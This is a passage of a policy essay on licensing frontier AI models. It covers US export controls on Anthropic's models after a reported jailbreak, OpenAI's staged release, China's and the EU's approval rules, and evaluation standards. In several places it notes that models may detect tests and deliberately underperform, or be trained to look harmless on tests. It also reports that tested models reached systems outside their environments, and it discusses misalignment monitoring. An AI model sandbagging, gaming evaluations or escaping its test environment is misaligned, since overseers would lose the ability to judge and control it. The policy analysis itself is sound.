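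Mayer Brown also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress that would give BIS power over remote access. The firm argues that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This is weak evidence, since legislators sometimes spell out powers an agency already has. The three opinions are a bigger problem for the department, because *Loper Bright* leaves courts little reason to defer to an agency that has contradicted itself, as the department had here.

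Treating the model itself as the controlled item was also new. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as expanding export law to "the mere usage" of AI.

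Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency review and public notice process they believed section 4817 required. They also asked what would persuade the department to restore access and who would decide.

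At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, confirmed that there had been no interagency review of the letter and said that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their sign-off to send an is-informed letter. An application to export Fable 5 would therefore have gone through more formal review than the decision to require a licence. Kessler may well be right about section 744.22, but his answer does not clearly settle the question about section 4817.

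### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Administration officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that it allowed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same software flaws. The company argued that holding every developer to this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

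Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. They wrote that its models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the shutdown had taken the best tools away from people defending computer systems. Their support matters because most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, and the government has not published its own evidence.

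On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared more about who was using the model than about the model itself, since they could check a list of organisations that run critical infrastructure but not the general public. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

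He withdrew the controls completely on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, it is hard to see why the old ones justified a recall, especially as Kessler named CAISI when House members asked who in the department assesses such risks. Neither Axios nor Fox Business, in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, could establish what had changed officials' minds.

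A small customer came closest to getting a court ruling. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute, and asked the judge to set the directive aside. Anthropic did not join the case.

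Legion dropped the suit once access returned, so no court ruled on whether the department can require a license for remote use of a model. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". By withdrawing the controls quickly, the government limited the damage to companies like Legion, but it also avoided a ruling on its legal theory, which the department can use again in its next letter.

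### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had been showing them to the government for about a month and had planned to launch them openly. Instead it gave them to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

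OpenAI's own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), used more delicate wording. It referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government" and described the limited preview as a short-term step taken at the government's request. Sol, the strongest of the models, had not reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety policy classes as critical. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "bad news" on social media.

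On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. OpenAI had therefore waited for the government's consent, although no law or letter required it to. Outsiders cannot know whether it would have agreed so readily if the government had not just shut down a competitor's product. Kessler saw the letter to Anthropic as a lesson for other companies. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

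### What remained after June

The government reversed the formal licence requirement for Anthropic's two models without giving up its claim to the power to impose one, and its influence over early access grew over the summer. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen which organisations could use their strongest hacking-capable models before everyone else. By mid-July the government was choosing, according to a CNBC report summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

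The administration finished the review framework required by the June order on 1 August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller developers and those that release open models. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covered and whether a company in the programme could still share a model with foreign governments. People in the industry had raised the second question about the May draft.

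On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. Three of the six had recently disclosed that models under test had reached systems outside the test environment, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

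Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the accord as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. None of its commitments gives the government a say over when a model is released, so the secret framework remains in place alongside it.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The companies promised to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then to review compliance, according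 to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Legally binding on companies | Text public | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | No | Yes | Still the basis for voluntary review |
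| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Yes | No, but reporters saw the letter | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | 26 June | No | OpenAI's announcement only | Government cleared a broad launch by 8 July |
| Review framework | 1 August | No | No | Still unpublished in mid-October |
| White House Accord | 29 September | No | Yes | First deadlines on 31 December and 31 January |

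### The arguments over speed, secrecy and favouritism

The government's best argument is that it had to act quickly. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials learned of the jailbreak, and a rule with a public comment period would have taken months. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Even Sacks, who had opposed licensing, supported the controls and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court". But urgency justifies the first few days of an emergency order better than the rest. By the second week, the department could at least have published its reasons and explained what Anthropic had to do.

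There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Describing the jailbreak in public would have helped anyone who wanted to use it, and a developer that knew the classified tests could train a model to look harmless on them. But a company could know who decides, how long a decision takes and how to contest it without learning anything useful to an attacker. Kessler told the House committee that he expected the government to write more rules on model releases but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

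Anthropic had objected to the process, not to the idea of blocking unsafe releases, and it later called for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. A large developer would probably find such rules easier to comply with than a start-up would, so Anthropic has an interest in proposing them. Still, companies rarely ask for a licensing power just after the government has used one against them.

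Critics worry most about favouritism. The government imposed its harshest measure on Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk, and some observers suspected retaliation. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's. It also imagines the government giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democrats. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

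Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell from the record so far whether the government treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently because of their models or because of the companies themselves. OpenAI was on better terms with the administration but also had to wait, which is evidence against simple retaliation. It was treated less harshly than Anthropic, but its model was not yet on the market, so the government could ask for a delay instead of a recall.

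Uncertainty does harm even if every decision is fair. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that abruptly cutting off foreign users from America's best models had undermined the government's own programme to promote AI exports. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". The lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh advised companies to start planning for the sudden loss of an AI model, much as they plan for other business interruptions.

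Members of Congress had similar complaints. At the July hearing Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies instead of general rules. In August a group of senators protested that the department and Anthropic had negotiated "outside of public view" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

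The department could meet part of this objection without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS, once it has worked out which abilities concern it, could list them in a category of the export regulations for items awaiting permanent classification. Every developer would then know which abilities trigger a licence requirement. BIS would still have to defend its claim that remote access is an export, but the rule would be published and would apply to Anthropic's competitors as well.

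## Defining which models and uses need approval

Every approval scheme needs a trigger, which is a fact about the model, its developer or its customers that determines who has to apply. If BIS listed the abilities that make a model dangerous, as Mayer Brown suggests, it would have to decide which models the list covers. A trigger that covers too many people creates unnecessary opposition to the scheme. If it covers too few, or companies can get around it, officials achieve little for their effort.

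### The possible triggers

Lawmakers have most often used training compute to define which models need approval. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, and so know in advance whether the rule applies. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it considered compute "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). But a compute threshold can miss capable or dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a Californian AI safety bill in September 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability with far less compute.

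Measured capability is closer to what worries governments. President Trump's order of June 2026 uses it, relying on the National Security Agency's hacking tests. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the rule applies to it, and by then the developer has paid for the training. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, because the same model can do much better with good prompts and extra software tools.

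A threshold based on the developer's size is easy to check and spares start-ups. California's frontier AI law of 2025 put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a well-funded new company can train a powerful model before it has any revenue. Size limits also work badly when they are added after a rule is issued. In India, a minister tried to confine a rule about "unreliable" models to large platforms without defining either term.

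Britain chose to regulate by use. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) quotes a July 2022 paper in which the government argued that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Existing regulators would each deal with AI in their own industries, though the government had admitted a year earlier that this could produce overlapping or contradictory rules. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the gap in this approach more obvious, because a general-purpose model has no single use and its developer may answer to no particular regulator. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate the most advanced models directly, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

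Export controls usually depend on the customer's country, so a customer can avoid them by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. BIS therefore often checks where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. This covers the subsidiary, but not an unrelated data centre in a third country that buys the chips and rents them out over the internet.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 combined several of these triggers. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and used exceptions and quotas to sort countries into three groups.

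The first group, the United States and 18 allies including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost without restriction. Most of the world was in the second group. According to Gibson Dunn, this group included some members of NATO and the European Union, as well as Israel and Singapore, because BIS thought their governments did not yet control AI chips as strictly as those in the first group did. BIS would normally refuse sales to the third group, countries under a US arms embargo such as China, Russia and Iran.

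For each country in the middle group, BIS would grant licences by default until the country reached a quota, and refuse them by default afterwards. The quota for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. That is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023. A single customer could also buy up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using any of its country's quota.

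Data-centre companies could avoid the quotas by applying for a special status. An American company with the most generous version could build almost anywhere, but had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside the first group, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export rules for telling companies where to keep their computing power.

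The rule's section on AI models was narrower. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Open-weight models were exempt. So was any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since there was little point in guarding a model when anyone could download a better one. American and allied companies could still deploy their own models in most countries if they met security standards. But BIS also claimed power over closed models trained abroad on chips made with American technology, which covered nearly all such models. Gibson Dunn doubted that all foreign developers would learn of this claim, let alone comply.

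The objections to the AI Diffusion Rule were mostly about chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association and SEMI, which represent chipmakers and their suppliers, complained to President Biden (Virtualization Review, 2025), as did a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia, which had the most sales to lose, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret" (heise online, *New export restrictions*). Countries left out of the first group were unhappy too (Dangor, 2025, *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*). In April seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would push other countries towards cheap Chinese chips (Jenner & Block, *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*).

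When the Commerce Department gave up enforcing the rule in May 2025, it promised to write a simpler one. GAO later decided that the press release announcing this was itself a rule, because it changed what companies had to do, and that the department should therefore have submitted it to Congress.

The replacement took 18 months. BIS sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In the meantime, the administration loosened some controls on China itself through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), judging some chip exports case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

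The formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 ended the country quotas and deleted the definition of "model weights", according to Gayed (2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). Nothing replaced the controls on weights, so the United States no longer has a published rule that identifies which AI models need an export licence.

The new controls on chips are aimed at fewer countries. The licence requirement that the repeal document added for Brazil and four Asian countries does not apply to buyers headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sales. Exporters also need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or other embargoed countries remote access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, which is only about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that linked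 data centres count as one, so an operator can't escape the requirement by dividing its Chinese customers among connected sites.

The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has narrowed its old position on remote use without abandoning it. The bureau said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026).

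In January 2025 Gibson Dunn expected the Trump administration to keep much of the Diffusion Rule because the worries behind it had not gone away. The administration dropped the rule, although those worries largely remained. The rule's breadth probably contributed to its failure. It put most of the world under quotas, which gave dozens of governments and the world's most valuable chip company a reason to fight it. The licence requirement for model weights affected very few companies and attracted much less criticism, but it was in the same document and was dropped with the rest. The replacement has fewer likely opponents, though it is too new to count as a success. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February to get a licence.

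### How a compute threshold ages

When the Biden administration first used a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, officials wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones, but the threshold stays fixed as the industry grows.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5 times a year, it grows tenfold in about 18 months and twentyfold in two years. In June 2025 Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, of which at most a handful had passed 10^26. If all their developers had kept up with the trend, the successors to these models would have reached 10^26 by the end of 2026. By June 2027 a threshold of 10^26 would also cover successors to models trained with only 5 × 10^24 operations.

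So a rule written for a handful of models could apply to more than 30 within two years, with no change to its text. The actual number may well be lower because some developers will fall behind or stop training large models, although new developers would add to it. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 45 and 148 models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. An agency that had hired staff to examine five models a year would have too few people long before then.

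The threshold also becomes too high as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the compute needed for language models halves roughly every eight months. After two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about an eighth as many. If the first model was dangerous enough to need a licence, the second would be just as dangerous but would not need one. Raising the threshold to keep the number of applicants steady would exempt more of these dangerous models, while lowering it to catch them would also require licences for many harmless ones.

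The threshold can instead be set relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimated that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The agency's workload would be predictable, but developers could not be sure in advance whether they needed a licence, because that would depend on their competitors' training runs, which are often secret. Such a rule would also stop covering older models even though their dangers had not changed. The Diffusion Rule deliberately did this by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one, so each new open model could have freed some closed models from control.

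### Who may change the number

If a threshold has to change, someone needs the power to change it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers of such models have extra duties but don't need a licence. The European Commission can change the number by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It can also put a smaller model in the category because of its capabilities or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong there. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make its case first, so it does less harm if it is somewhat out of date.

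California's 2025 law set its threshold at 10^26 operations. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. BIS could have changed the threshold in the Diffusion Rule by amending its own regulation, and Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise it over time. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency can change what the order covers by changing the tests.

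A threshold that is easy to change is less likely to become obsolete, but it is also easier to weaken. An agency could exempt every developer by raising the threshold a hundredfold, without repealing anything, and few people outside the industry would notice. The law can limit this risk by requiring the agency to review the threshold every year and to publish its reasons and the number of models covered. Leaving a threshold unchanged is no safer, as the United States learned when faster computers made its limits on the length of encryption keys obsolete.

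### China's generative AI rules

China used a different trigger and still has its approval requirement after more than three years. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet, published draft rules on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, and accepted comments for a month. The drafters then softened almost every demanding clause. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August.

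| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China | Services to the public in mainland China; organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt |
| Security assessment and filing | Before any service to the public | For services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
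| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Users' identity | Provider must require users' real identities | Clause dropped |
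| Unlawful output | Provider must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Provider must stop and remove the content, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline for retraining |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fines; warnings, orders to correct and suspension where no other law applies |

Some of the draft's duties were impossible to meet, because no developer can guarantee that a language model's answers are true or that billions of pages of training text are accurate. A company that took the draft literally could not have launched a chatbot. The final text instead requires companies to make an effort to meet these standards, and they can at least document that effort.

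The change in coverage mattered as much. The draft mentioned research and development without exempting anyone, so a laboratory could not be sure it was free to experiment. The final text exempts companies, universities and research institutes that do not offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. A bank can build a model for its own staff, and a developer can train and test a new one, without asking the CAC. The exemption depends on who uses the model, however powerful it is, so a very capable model that a company uses only internally is outside the scheme. This would be a serious gap if the aim were to prevent a catastrophe.

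The remaining trigger, a service's ability to influence public opinion or mobilise people, is vague enough to cover almost any popular chatbot. It came from older Chinese internet rules, so officials already had procedures for it. They had required security assessments from such services since 2018 and filings about recommendation algorithms since 2022.

A provider first tests its own model or hires someone to do so. A technical document of February 2024 lists what to check, including one set of questions the model should refuse to answer and another it should not refuse. The provider gives the provincial office of the CAC the results, information about its training data and its list of blocked keywords. Officials can question the provider and test the model themselves before the application goes to the national office, which issues a filing number. The law calls this filing rather than licensing,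 but a provider that needs a number cannot lawfully launch without one. Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance.

By 31 October 2026 the national office had accepted filings for 1,245 services, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office, and must then show users the model's name and number. Another 955 apps had gone through this lighter process, 224 of them in the same two months, so local registrations are now growing faster than national filings. Shanghai alone had registered 211 by early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai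 registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

A filing also covers particular settings. A headline carried by Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple's AI service completed a filing in November to add tablets and laptops. The official count includes only successful filings. It shows that the system has not blocked the industry, but measuring the burden would also require the number of refusals, withdrawn applications and months spent waiting.

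### Why China kept the requirement

The narrower scope helps explain why China's rule has lasted. The CAC exempted research and internal use, which spared people who would otherwise have had good reason to complain, and its lighter process for apps kept hundreds of small companies out of the national queue. The agency also had provincial offices and working procedures from the start, while India's ministry had neither when it demanded permission for untested models a few months later.

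China's political system also helps explain why its approval rules have lasted. No opposition party can win an election and cancel them, and a company that wants to stay in business is unlikely to sue the CAC. The ruling party also wants to keep the requirement so it can control what chatbots tell people about politics. That motive doesn't fade after several years without an accident, as support for a safety rule might.

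But even under one-party rule, Chinese officials sometimes retreat when a rule threatens an important industry. In December 2023 another Chinese regulator proposed limits on spending in online games. Shares in Tencent and NetEase, the two largest games companies, fell sharply the same day, and within about a month the proposal was gone from the regulator's website. It was only a draft, so the comparison is imperfect, but the AI rules might not have survived in their April form either.

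A democracy could copy the research exemption and the separate process for apps built on approved models, but it would have much more trouble copying the rule that a service needs approval if it might influence public opinion. In the United States, such a rule would restrict speech for its effect on politics, and a court would very probably strike it down as a prior restraint.

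## Setting the standard a model must meet

The standard determines which of the applicants covered by the trigger get approval. India's advisory included no test, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick did not tell Anthropic in his letter what to fix. Applicants can't prepare for a rule like that. Without a standard, it is also hard for the reviewing official to defend a refusal in court or an approval after an accident, so the official's safest choice is to wait.

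### Test results, safety cases and audited processes

The simplest standard is a fixed test result. The regulator publishes a test and a pass mark, and anyone who runs the test properly should get the same answer. But the test may measure the wrong thing. *Certified Safe* recounts how an American drug company's laboratory cleared a new liquid medicine in 1937 after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and the poisonings that followed led Congress to require drug approval a year later.

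AI models pose a distinct difficulty because many safety tests look for a dangerous ability, and a model passes if it doesn't complete the task. It may fail to complete it because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it badly, or because it detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a main claim, splits it into smaller ones and attaches test results, design documents or operating records to each. The reviewer looks for steps in the argument that don't follow and evidence that doesn't support the claim. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted the safety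 case.

Safety cases suit products that have no standard test, but they let a developer argue towards a conclusion it has already reached. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. He blamed the manufacturer, the defence ministry's project team and the company that was supposed to be the independent adviser.

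Process certification covers how a developer works: who signs off a release, how staff record test results, and what happens after an incident. One certificate can cover many models, which is useful when a company updates its product every few weeks. But good procedures on paper don't guarantee a good product. The German inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, for years while PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the silicone.

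*Certified Safe* proposes a mixture for AI. While the developer trains the model, the regulator writes a list of requirements and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list. Both sides would know the standard before the model was finished. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that two of the biggest obstacles are writing a complete list of requirements for safe release and designing reliable experiments to test them.

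### The EU's high-risk rules

The European Union passed its AI Act before anyone had written the technical standards that parts of it depend on. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers or assessing asylum claims, and systems that serve as safety components in products the EU already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

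Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must put it through a conformity assessment. The developer has to show that it has managed the risks, checked the training data, kept technical documents and made human oversight possible. For most of the sensitive tasks, the developer does the assessment itself. It compares the system and its paperwork with the law, signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. If a product already needs an outside inspection, the inspectors check the AI as well. The inspectors, usually private companies known as notified bodies, can refuse a certificate, so this part of the process works much like licensing.

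The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and remaining risks that are "judged to be acceptable", but it gives no figure for either. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, were meant to supply the detail. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, so the authorities must assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

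According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

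One cause was that the Commission requested the standards before lawmakers had agreed on the Act, so the drafters worked from a text that kept changing. They also had to reach consensus among national delegations, and many of the experts were volunteers with other jobs. The subject was probably harder than usual too. Engineers know how to measure the strength of a lift cable, but they have no agreed way to measure whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly.

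In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until after it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with a final date in case they never were. The Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. Their amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the duties for sensitive tasks from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the first duties would have applied.

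The Omnibus gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay. National governments had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act, and the Commission argued that simpler rules would help European companies compete.

Critics attacked the postponement from both sides. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus has only given the EU more time. She calls its changes "more cosmetic than real". More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions had warned in November 2025 that the Commission's wider package would roll back digital rights. The amendment leaves people whom hiring systems reject unfairly without the Act's protection for another 16 months.

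The Commission was right that companies lacked the standards they had been promised, but the Act never made those standards a condition of compliance. Most companies could have worked from the text of the law and done without the presumption of conformity. The Act also lets the Commission write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption, when the standards bodies miss a deadline, but the Commission asked for more time instead. The new dates are fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, companies will be in the same position in December 2027 and will have a precedent for asking for another delay.

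Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It refers developers to a code of practice, but according to the European Parliament's note, following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### What evaluations can support now

A licensing agency for frontier models would have trouble writing a detailed standard because much of the science is unsettled. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) identifies unsolved problems at every stage of risk management, including how much risk to accept and how to decide on deployment. Established methods start from a product's intended use, but developers of frontier models also have to anticipate misuse, and the methods for this are immature. In some areas, experts agree on what to do but companies don't do it. A licence condition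 could fix that, but it wouldn't help where scientists don't have the measurements a standard would need.

Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to measure the most it could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, so METR (2026) could not use these fixed tests to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Anthropic's own best task-based tests of automated research have also become too easy to be informative, according to a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

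Anthropic now relies on something close to a safety case. Its *Risk Report* (2026) uses a chain of eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment (having aims their developers did not intend). The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misalignment, and that Anthropic has considered the right threats. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

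On 20 October, METR published a review of this argument by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, but only as a best guess. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

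Under a licensing scheme, Anthropic would probably have won approval with this file. But the reviewers accepted the conclusion mainly because of what the models could not do, and that reason weakens as models become more capable. An approval based on it should therefore expire when the developer releases a more capable model.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and METR says it changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

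### Who may judge

The developer knows its model best but also has the most to gain from approving it. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's previous risk report had treated a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", a mistake that an outsider is more likely to catch. The August report includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review is not independent. Lawmakers can make self-assessment more reliable by punishing false statements, protecting whistleblowers and giving the authorities access to the underlying files. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, similarly recommends that companies design and disclose their safety practices and that government bodies check them. Aircraft regulators go further and delegate some of the checking to manufacturers' employees.

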